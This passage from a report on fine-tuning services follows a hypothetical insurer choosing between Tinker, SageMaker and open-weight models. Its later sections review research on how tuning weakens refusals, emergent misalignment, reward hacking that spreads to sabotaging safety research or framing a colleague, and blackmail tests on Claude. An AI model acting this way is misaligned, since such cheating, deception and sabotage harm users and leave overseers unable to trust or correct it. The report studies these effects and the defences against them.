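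| Who chooses the algorithm? | Amazon, which uses GRPO | Amazon supplies the training recipes; the customer chooses which to use, in what order and with what mix of data |
| Who can block the data or model? | Amazon, which moderates Nova's answers and decides who may loosen the settings | Amazon, which approves subscribers, may scan the model's use and can suspend access |
| Who holds the weights, and where do they run? | Amazon, on Bedrock | Amazon, on Bedrock or SageMaker |
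| Who switches the model off? | Amazon, when it withdraws the base model | Amazon, presumably under the same rules once the customer imports the model into Bedrock |

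## Tinker, SageMaker training sessions and Amazon Ergo: customer-written training on open-weight models

Amazon, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of the Nova, Gemini and GPT models they fine-tune for customers. A customer who wants to take the trained model elsewhere can train an open-weight one instead. Several companies now rent out the machines for this and let the customer write the training program, while the provider only runs the computation.

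### A training loop in four calls

Thinking Machines, the AI company founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released a service of this kind called Tinker in October 2025 and made it generally available that December. The customer writes a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions, or calls, to Thinking Machines' GPUs. The service's documentation, *Tinker*, lists four main calls: sample, forward_backward, optim_step and save_state.

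If the insurer wanted to train its claims assistant by reinforcement learning, a simplified version of its program would look like this:

```
adapter = new_adapter(open_model, rank=32)

for claims in training_batches:
    answers    = sample(adapter, claims, 8 per claim)
    scores     = grade(answers, adjusters_decisions)
    advantages = scores - average score for each claim
    forward_backward(adapter, answers, advantages)
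    optim_step(adapter, learning_rate)
    save_state(adapter)
```

As in the service Microsoft described in June, *sample* generates the answers, *forward_backward* calculates how the weights should change, and *optim_step* changes them. The *save_state* call saves a checkpoint. The scoring lines again run on the insurer's own computer.

Because *forward_backward* adds up the changes without applying them, the insurer can send a large batch in several pieces before it calls *optim_step*. Thinking Machines spreads the calculations across its GPUs and handles any failures.

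Sampling and training don't always use exactly the same model. The answers may come from weights that are a few steps old, and small numerical differences can creep in even when the weights match. One of Tinker's built-in methods, importance sampling, corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by a ratio:

token's contribution = (p / q) × advantage

Here q is the token's probability when the model wrote it and p is its probability now. A token whose probability has risen from 30% to 33% gets a weight of 1.1. A November 2025 version of Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* warns that training can become unstable without this correction.

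For supervised fine-tuning, the insurer would delete the sampling and grading lines, send the adjusters' own letters to *forward_backward*, and choose a different built-in loss. The insurer can also change the order of the steps. The AI developer Nous Research connected its own reinforcement learning software to Tinker and kept the model generating new answers while the training step was still running. In a short comparison, this setup reached an average reward of 0.9 in two minutes, compared with three minutes for Tinker's step-by-step version. The test was very small, but customers running an ordinary Bedrock or Foundry job can't try such a change.

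### Bringing back the human feedback

Customers who write their own training loop can also rebuild the RLHF pipeline that Google used to sell, including the reward model. For the reward model, the insurer needs a loss that compares two letters at once. Tinker accepts custom losses, and Thinking Machines suggests the Bradley-Terry formula as a practical use for them. Custom losses are slower because the service has to run the model an extra time to compute the probabilities that the customer's function uses.

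One way to build the reward model is to show an open-weight model a claim and a letter, ask whether an experienced adjuster would send the letter, and use the logarithm of the probability of "yes" as the letter's score. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for the letter the adjuster preferred and 0.3 for the other. The scores differ by ln(0.6) − ln(0.3), or about 0.69. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference gives a predicted 67% chance that the adjuster prefers the first letter, and the loss is 0.41. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the predicted chance rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

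The insurer tests this reward model on held-out pairs, then uses it in place of *grade* in the loop above. The insurer's program can also subtract the usual penalty for drift, calculated from the probabilities that the trained and untrained models give each letter.

Unlike Google's old service, the loop can collect new human judgements during training. This is useful because a reward model becomes less reliable as the main model starts writing letters unlike those the adjusters ranked. The insurer could pause every 50 steps, have a few adjusters spend an afternoon comparing 40 pairs of the newest letters, and update the reward model before continuing.

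This work requires someone who can write and debug training code. If the insurer's code gets the sign of the advantage wrong, the service will run it as written and train the model to make bad decisions.

### What a LoRA adapter changes

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters. A large model consists mostly of big tables of weights, called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

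W′ = W + B × A

With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original number. When the model runs, A reduces 4,096 input numbers to 16 and B expands them to 4,096 again, so the adapter's output depends on the input only through those 16 numbers. Tinker's default rank is 32, which doubles the size of the adapter. In November 2025 the highest rank it allowed was 128, which gives about a million weights per matrix of this size.

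Whether such a small addition is enough depends on how much the model has to learn. Thinking Machines' rough rule for supervised fine-tuning is that LoRA works well if the adapter has at least as many weights as there are tokens in the training answers. A rank-32 adapter covering every matrix in the layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 84 million weights. By this rule, the insurer could train it on up to about 210,000 letters of 400 tokens each, which is probably more good letters than the insurer has. Decades of claims files, however, could run to billions of tokens, and Thinking Machines says LoRA does significantly worse than full training at that scale.

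Reinforcement learning puts much less information into the model. A grader that marks answers right or wrong supplies at most one bit per answer. Grading eight answers to each of 200 claims over 15 passes therefore supplies at most 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes. This makes it plausible that LoRA performs about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, even at low ranks, as Thinking Machines reports.

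SiliconANGLE (2025) is more cautious, noting that LoRA often produces lower-quality models than standard fine-tuning. Some of those results may come from a learning rate that is too low. LoRA needs a higher rate, often 20 to 100 times higher according to Thinking Machines, and people who convert old training code tend to forget to raise it. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in defending LoRA, since it sells only LoRA training, but it is open about where the method falls short.

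### How customers share one base model

Because LoRA doesn't alter the original matrix, many customers can use the same copy. For customer i, the machine calculates:

output = W × x + Bᵢ × (Aᵢ × x)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer. The first term uses the shared weights, so the machine can process many customers' requests together. The second term uses only the adapter of the customer who sent the request. For the matrix above, with a rank of 16, the shared term takes 16.8 million multiplications per token and the adapter term takes 131,072.

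Sharing the base model also saves memory. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB and its rank-32 adapter about 0.17 GB. Fully tuned copies for a hundred customers would take up 1,600 GB, while one shared model with a hundred adapters would take up about 33 GB.

The same method works during training. Each customer's *forward_backward* call passes through the shared weights but produces changes only for that customer's adapter, so one customer's training can't disturb another's. Moritz and Griggs (2025), who work on the training software SkyRL, suggest thinking of a service like Tinker as one that answers requests and can also run the calculation backwards. Full fine-tuning prevents this sharing because every customer needs a separate W. That may be one reason Thinking Machines started with LoRA, though in November 2025 it said it expected to add full fine-tuning.

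A provider with thousands of adapters can't keep them all in GPU memory. AWS News Feed's *Amazon SageMaker AI in 2025, a year in review part 1* (2026) describes how SageMaker loads adapters when requests arrive and drops the least popular ones when memory runs out. If an insurer uses its adapter for only a few claims a day, the first request will probably be slower.

### Amazon's two versions

Amazon gives SageMaker customers two ways to write more of the training themselves. It launched the first, multi-turn reinforcement learning, in June 2026. As in Nova Forge, the model works through whole tasks in the customer's software, but the customer doesn't need a Forge subscription or a Nova model. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) lists one Nova model and three open-weight models, from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google. The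 customer's software can run on any infrastructure. Amazon charges for the tokens it processes.

Here the customer writes the practice task and the scoring, while Amazon runs the training loop. Amazon reports the average reward and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k can overstate how well a claims assistant will perform, because a claimant gets only one decision. If the model decides a claim correctly 30% of the time, its pass@4 is 76%, assuming the attempts are independent.

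Training sessions are Amazon's closer counterpart to Tinker. The customer's loop uses three calls, which have the same names as Tinker's calls other than *save_state*. According to AWS, the model stays loaded on the GPUs between calls, the reward or loss function runs on the customer's machine, and customers can combine supervised and reinforcement learning in one program. SageMaker registers the checkpoints, which the customer can deploy on SageMaker or Bedrock.

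It isn't clear which models customers can use. Amazon's product page lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, followed by a leftover note to "confirm full model list". The service runs in Virginia, Oregon and Mumbai, so it won't suit customers whose data must stay in Canada or Europe.

Even customers in those regions should check where their data goes. Amazon says customers train on data in the region they choose, but according to AWS's *Serverless model customization*, some evaluation features may send data to other regions in the same part of the world. An insurer that trains in Oregon could have the claims it uses for testing sent elsewhere in the United States.

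### Two large American models

Thinking Machines also released its own open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, and Amazon released its own, Ergo, on December 1. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon said customers had particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider.

| | Inkling | Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 975 billion, of which 41 billion work on each token | 1.1 trillion, of which 55 billion work on each token |
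| Licence | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | Amazon's own |
| Managed tuning by its developer | LoRA on Tinker, with a loop the customer writes | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on SageMaker |
| What the customer can take away | The base model and the adapter | The base model and the adapter |

The figures for Inkling come from IBM, and Ergo's size and licence from TrustList's *Ergo launch*.

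Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model commercially, and its copyright permission is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to the terms. The insurer's lawyers will already know that licence but will have to read Amazon's more carefully, especially any terms that limit what customers may do with a tuned version or that let Amazon end the licence.

Amazon advertises supervised fine-tuning for Ergo on SageMaker but doesn't mention preference tuning or reinforcement learning. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) confirms that customers can download the weights, so an insurer that wants either method can train the model on other machines.

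Ergo needs a lot of GPUs. It uses only about 5% of its weights for any one token, but the machine has to hold all of them in memory. The smallest version takes up 626 GB, and a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 GB of GPU memory, which leaves almost no room for processing requests. Training needs more memory than that. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), noted that Ergo works with the most popular software for running open models, but that Amazon had optimised it for its own chips, so it was unclear how easily customers could run it elsewhere.

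A smaller model may be better for a claims assistant. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which customers can tune on SageMaker, takes up about 54 GB at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a single large GPU.

### How far behind the closed models?

When Thinking Machines released Inkling, it said the model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The company recommended Inkling as a base for customisation.

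Amazon published Ergo's scores on a dozen tests, alongside those of other open models and the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open competitor.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, professional work | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA, professional work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| DeepSWE, coding | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
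| FrontierSWE v2, coding | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's own test | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |

The gap is small on professional work and on one of the coding tests, where Kimi beats every closed model. On the other three tests, the best closed model scores roughly double the better open model or more.

Reading a claim and drafting a letter looks more like the first group, which is encouraging for the insurer. However, models with very different abilities can get similar scores on GDPval-AA. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra gets 78.7 there but only 3.7 on DeepSWE. On Briefcase-AA, a third test of professional work, the best closed model is 182 points ahead of Ergo on an Elo scale. If the scale works as it does in chess, the closed model would win about three comparisons in four.

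Ergo's ranking also depends on the choice of tests. It scores highest among open-weight models on all three of Amazon's internal tests, but Kimi beats it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon says that it kept the data for its internal tests out of Ergo's training and that these tests best predict performance on real problems. That may be true, but the tasks come from Amazon's businesses, and a model that Amazon built could suit them even if it never trained on the test data.

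None of these scores compares a tuned open model with an untuned closed one, which is the choice the insurer faces. A SageMaker tool can help by ranking models, including Claude and GPT models, on the customer's own test, although it can tune only the open-weight ones. If a prompted closed model scores much higher on claims held back from training, the insurer has to decide how much the right to keep the tuned model's weights is worth.

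### Chinese models in American services

Chinese companies supply many of the models that customers tune this way. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said in July that these companies had dominated open-weight AI for the past year. AWS's *Model customization* lists 38 open-weight models that customers can tune on SageMaker, and 22 of them come from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Together AI also supports customer-written training loops, and its *Together Post-Training* advertises the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

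Running a Chinese model on an American server doesn't in itself send data to China. A more serious security worry is that the developer could have trained a bias or hidden weakness into the model before releasing it. Ordinary tests would miss such a flaw, and the customer's tuning might not remove it.

If the insurer later wanted to replace a Chinese model, it would have to repeat the training. It couldn't move an adapter from Qwen to Ergo, because B and A only work when added to the matrices they were trained with. But it could reuse its claims, grader and loop, and on Tinker it could change the base model by editing one string in the program. It would then have to test everything again, which would be a much bigger job for a company that had built the model into dozens of products.

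A customer that wants to avoid Chinese models also has to decide what counts as one. Two of the DeepSeek models on Amazon's list are versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further. Inkling is American, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in its final training phase. An insurer whose clients object to Chinese models would want to settle such cases before spending months on a model.

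### What leaving would involve

Suppose the insurer tunes Inkling on Tinker and Thinking Machines later closes the service, as OpenAI is doing with its own. The insurer can get the base model from the public site Hugging Face. If it downloaded its adapter in time, it can combine the two and run the same claims assistant on machines rented elsewhere. An OpenAI customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 nano could not do this in October.

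The insurer could probably also keep most of its training program. Fireworks AI, Baseten's *TrainingClient*, Amazon and Microsoft use several of the same names for their calls, including *forward_backward* or a variant of it. The details differ, and a provider has to support the insurer's base model, but moving the program should be far easier than rewriting it.

This protects the insurer from losing its current model, but it doesn't guarantee a better one in two years. That depends on whether Amazon, Alibaba and others keep giving away models that are expensive to train. A customer with its own weights also still needs someone's chips to run them.

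The insurer also takes over the safety work. On Foundry, Microsoft tests a tuned GPT-4o before deployment and filters its answers afterwards. Once the insurer runs a downloaded model on its own servers, nobody else checks whether the model still refuses to invent a pretext for rejecting a valid claim. Amazon includes safety tests in SageMaker, but the insurer has to choose suitable tests and decide what counts as a pass. The insurer also needs its own filters and logs, and someone with the authority to switch the assistant off.

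Because the insurer writes the loop, it can build some of this into the training. It could make one prompt in ten a request the assistant ought to refuse, and have the grader reward a refusal. It should also include some legitimate requests that sound alarming, or the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions an assault.

### The six questions

| Question | Tinker | SageMaker training sessions |
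|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the base model and its stage? | Thinking Machines offers a list of open-weight models; its 2025 examples include Llama 3.1 8B both with and without Meta's instruction training | Amazon decides which models to support, and names only gpt-oss-20b |
| Who defines a good answer? | The customer, with code on its own computer | The customer, with code on its own computer |
| Who chooses the algorithm? | The customer, as long as it trains a LoRA adapter | The customer |
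| Who can block the data or model? | Thinking Machines controls access to its machines, but can't stop a copy the customer has downloaded | Amazon controls access to its machines, but not to a copy the customer runs elsewhere |
| Who holds the weights, and where do they run? | The customer can download the adapter and run it with the public base model anywhere | The customer owns them, and can deploy them on Bedrock or SageMaker |
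| Who switches the model off? | The customer, once it has copies of both the adapter and the base model | The customer, if it keeps its own copy; otherwise Amazon can withdraw the hosting |

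## Experiments on how tuning changes a model's safety behaviour

Tuning a model for one task can change how it behaves on others, including which harmful requests it refuses. Researchers usually study this by training a model on a narrow set of examples, then comparing it with the original on requests largely unrelated to the training.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's ordinary service. They collected 330 requests that the model should refuse, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the researchers counted how many scored 5.

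Before tuning, 1.8% did. After five passes through just 10 openly harmful examples, 88.8% did. The job cost less than $0.20.

The second part of the study is more relevant to an insurer, which wouldn't upload harmful examples on purpose. Qi and colleagues also tuned the model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. One pass through either collection raised the share of very harmful answers, from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. The model had the same standing instructions before and after each job, so a change in those instructions can't explain the increase.

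Meta's Llama 2 showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. On that model, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Tuning on harmless data weakened some kinds of refusal more than others, and refusals of requests involving fraud and economic harm were among the worst affected. The study also showed that a determined customer can evade a provider's screening.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is no longer available, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 138 harmless tuning jobs on eight open-weight chat models. They counted a job as weakening refusals if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

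How often tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. The researchers ran 21 LoRA jobs on each dataset across seven of the models, each using 1,600 examples. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 jobs, Dolly in 18, a set of programming instructions in 15, and medical exam questions in none. School maths problems weakened them in only three jobs, all on the same model.

The insurer's data falls in between. Choosing whether to pay, refuse or refer a claim resembles answering an exam question, while drafting a letter is closer to the open-ended writing in Alpaca. Training the model only on the decisions may therefore be safer than training it on both, but the insurer would have to test this.

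Exam-style data may not be safe either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that tuning Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems substantially weakened its refusals. Cao and colleagues tuned the same model on the same problems and found almost no change. Their tuned model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. Different training settings may explain the disagreement.

Identical settings can still produce different results. Cao and colleagues ran each job three times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The three results typically differed by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. An insurer that retrains its assistant on the same file could, by chance, get a noticeably less safe model.

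To help explain what tuning changes, researchers in the same study trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied each classifier, unchanged, to the tuned versions of that model.

At the end of the request, the classifier worked as well in all 138 tuned models as it had before tuning, even in one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But just before the answer began, models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with a median of 87% for the others.

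The tuned models still seem to recognise harmful requests, but they act on that recognition less often. This is mildly encouraging because repairing the models may not require teaching them again what counts as harmful.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is now usually called emergent misalignment.

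One control used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code itself can't be the whole cause. In the original dataset, the assistant secretly adds flaws to the work of a user who trusts it, whereas in the control it does what the user asked. Later researchers have reused the comparison, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls the "intent control".

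If the insurer's training file contains refusal letters but leaves out the policy exclusions behind them, the examples may look like an assistant turning down valid claims. As a precaution based on the control, the insurer could add the relevant clause to each prompt to show a legitimate reason for the refusal. This extrapolates from code to claims, but adding the clauses takes little work and should make the decisions more accurate anyway.

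Ordinary safety tests can miss emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while behaving worse in open-ended conversation. A provider that tests tuned models mainly with direct requests could therefore approve a model that gives harmful advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger set of follow-up experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated questions in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each subject. They then tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and tested the resulting models on 44 unrelated questions.

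Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer is less likely to notice subtly wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect examples. With health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the examples were subtly wrong, whereas with code it took three quarters. Most insurers' files surely contain a smaller share of errors, but an insurer training on past decisions from an office that routinely underpaid claims might come close to those levels.

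To find out why the effect spreads, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature became more active in every misaligned model. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the tuned models behave better.

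The researchers propose that a model learns many kinds of character during pre-training, and that training on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it, along with the rest of that character's behaviour. The experiments support this fairly well, though other features also contributed.

### When a grader rewards bad answers

Wang and colleagues tested whether bad behaviour still spreads under reinforcement fine-tuning, which gives the model only a score and no bad answers to imitate. They used o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, in four subjects. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and a control grader rewarded accurate ones.

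Training with the first grader produced significant misalignment in many of the subjects. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, so the developer's safety training gave some protection. Some of the misaligned models referred to an alternative character, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning.

Few customers would deliberately reward inaccuracy, but the insurer could do it by accident. If its grader gives extra points for keeping payouts low, the model can score higher by refusing some valid claims. Training would then teach it to give people wrong answers about money they are owed.

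The damage was easy to reverse in at least one case. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The insurer would also only know to try this repair if it had found the problem in testing.

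### Does learned cheating spread?

Reward hacking is a more realistic worry because it can happen even when the customer means no harm. Taylor and colleagues reported in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) that training models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks led to misbehaviour elsewhere. In another 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's own production training. Models that learned to cheat there later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

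*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the misbehaviour doesn't spread in the same way. The logic is similar to that of the insecure-code control.

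Attempts to repeat the Anthropic result on open models have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open-weight models. The control runs used the same training with the loopholes closed.

The models readily learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but misalignment did not rise consistently. In one test, the model could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One small model that had learned to cheat did this in 65% of trials. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, barely changed in the main version of the experiment.

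Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail and a cheating one could pass. Training lasted only 24 steps of four problems each. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained with the loopholes closed did not. With inoculation prompting, the cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

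Two other results suggest a weaker effect. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* found no misaligned behaviour, but this is weak evidence because its models rarely cheated successfully.

Learned cheating can spread, but how far depends heavily on the model and the training environment. A loophole in a customer's grader is therefore a possible safety problem as well as a source of misleading scores. The insurer also has reason to look for cheating early, because Jose and Stastny's whole run used only 96 problems, about half the size of a job with 200 claims, and some models still started cheating almost every time.

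Closing the loophole is the best remedy, because the finished assistant then has no reason to cheat. If that isn't possible, the insurer could try an inoculation prompt, since it writes the training prompts itself. But it would have to remove the permission to cheat after training, which goes against Microsoft's advice to keep the same standing instructions. The method also isn't guaranteed to work. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge.

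### Can customers improve alignment by tuning?

A small amount of good training might improve a model's behaviour in general, just as a small amount of bad training can worsen it. Anthropic has published encouraging evidence for this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it was working on its own and could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different datasets and repeated the tests.

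| Training data | Approximate size | Tests in which Claude misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger version of the previous set | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

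The advice dataset did as well as one 28 times its size, although it was much less similar to the tests. In its conversations, Claude helps a person think through a dilemma, while in the tests Claude faces the dilemma itself and has to act.

The advice also carried over better to new situations, and the model trained on it performed best on a separate audit of a wider range of behaviour. Training on situations that resembled the test raised the test score but didn't improve behaviour much elsewhere. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

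The quality of the answers strongly affected the model's behaviour. In the last stage of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests, almost as often as with no training.

The lesson for the insurer is to include adjusters' reasons in the training data along with their decisions. It could supply 3 million tokens, which is fewer than 900 examples at 3,400 tokens for a claim and its letter. But Anthropic used its own model and tools, so the insurer can't assume that the same amount would be enough with different ones. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

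OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared models trained on documents about well-behaved AI with models trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two groups had similar alignment scores on realistic chat and agent tests.

Jose and Stastny found that this kind of training can backfire. Before the reinforcement learning described above, they trained some models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models endorsed the idea when questioned, even under pressure. But after learning to cheat, they were more misaligned than models that were not trained on the documents, so a model's answers about its values can be a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

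Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success reported seven months earlier in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best. A customer can probably improve its assistant's behaviour in situations like those in the training data, but can't count on an improvement elsewhere.

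### Defences and what they cost

Providers could build protection into the training process. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to do this on small Qwen models. A good defence should stop the effects of bad training from spreading to the model's other behaviour, without making it harder for other customers to teach the model legitimate tasks.

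One defence penalises drift from the original model, as RLHF does. Another uses a persona vector, a pattern of internal activity associated with an "evil" character. The provider adds the pattern during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction, and removes it afterwards. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting and mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, which they chose either at random or by a scoring method.

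The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions after training on bad legal advice, and how well it learned two harmless tasks. One was arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings, which conflicted with the model's earlier training. The other was a maths task that used reinforcement learning.

| Defence | Misaligned answers | Correct on altered arithmetic | Correct on maths |
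|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.1% | 0% | 66% |
| Tuning without a defence | 25.3% | 30% | 91% |
| Drift penalty | 2.2% | 0% | 88% |
| Persona vector | 1.0% | 35% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.5% | 35% | 91% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.3% | 29% | 91% |
| Selected harmless examples | 0.8% | 36% | Not tested |

The drift penalty stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic. It did not have this effect when the researchers taught the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language it hardly knew, so the penalty's effect on learning depends on the task. At the strength shown here, the persona vector left the model much worse at maths than before training.

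Adding harmless examples has the best overall record. To choose them, the researchers compared how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones predicted each answer:

score = (misaligned models' average loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the answer, and ε is a small number that stops very low losses from distorting the ranking. If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score, ignoring ε, is (1.5 − 1.0) / 1.0 = 0.5. With losses of 2.0 and 2.2, it is (2.2 − 2.0) / 2.0 = 0.1. A high score means that the misaligned models predict the answer much worse than the aligned model does, so training on high-scoring examples should move the model away from misalignment.

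This defence also has limits. Even with the selected examples, about 15% of the model's general answers were incoherent after the bad legal training, compared with 1% before tuning. Most of the figures, including the first two columns of results in the table, come from single runs, which is a weakness given how much Cao and colleagues' results varied between seeds.

Adding safety data only partly prevents fine-tuning from weakening refusals. When Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 examples of refusals and other safety data into the Alpaca training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of very harmful answers fell from 31.8% to around 20%, which was still nearly four times the rate before fine-tuning.

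Other researchers have proposed defences specifically for tuning services. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some earlier methods failed after five passes through data containing harmful examples, while its own still worked after 50. The method in *RefusalGuard* preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA training on the maths problems and kept the model's accuracy competitive. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) proposes strengthening the model before any customer tunes it, so the provider doesn't need to see the customer's data.

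Most of these methods require control of the training process, so a Bedrock or Foundry customer with an ordinary tuning job depends on the provider to apply them. Mixing in harmless examples is the main exception, since any customer can add them to a supervised training file. On Tinker, the insurer could also add a drift penalty.

### How well the evidence fits current services

Outsiders used a commercial tuning service in only two of these studies. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o, both through OpenAI, which is about to retire GPT-4o too. Wang and colleagues worked inside OpenAI and Kutasov and colleagues inside Anthropic, both on models that are now old.

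Most of the other experiments used open-weight models outside the commercial tuning services. Customers can still tune a few of those models, including Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 32B complied with 2% of harmful requests before tuning and between 13% and 22% after training on everyday or programming instructions.

None of the experiments covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, Nova 2 Lite or GPT-5, and providers may have added protections, so the exact percentages won't apply to current services. But refusals have weakened after tuning in so many models that customers should expect the same until their own tests show otherwise.

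### Tests before and after tuning

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* warns that good performance on the task doesn't show that a model is still safe after tuning. The insurer needs several sets of test questions.

| Test set | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Claims held back from training | A water-damage claim with a known outcome | Whether tuning improved the decisions |
| Requests to refuse | A manager wants a pretext to reject a valid claim | Weaker refusals |
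| Legitimate requests that sound alarming | A claimant describes an assault | Too many refusals |
| Open-ended questions unrelated to insurance | Someone needs money quickly | Emergent misalignment |
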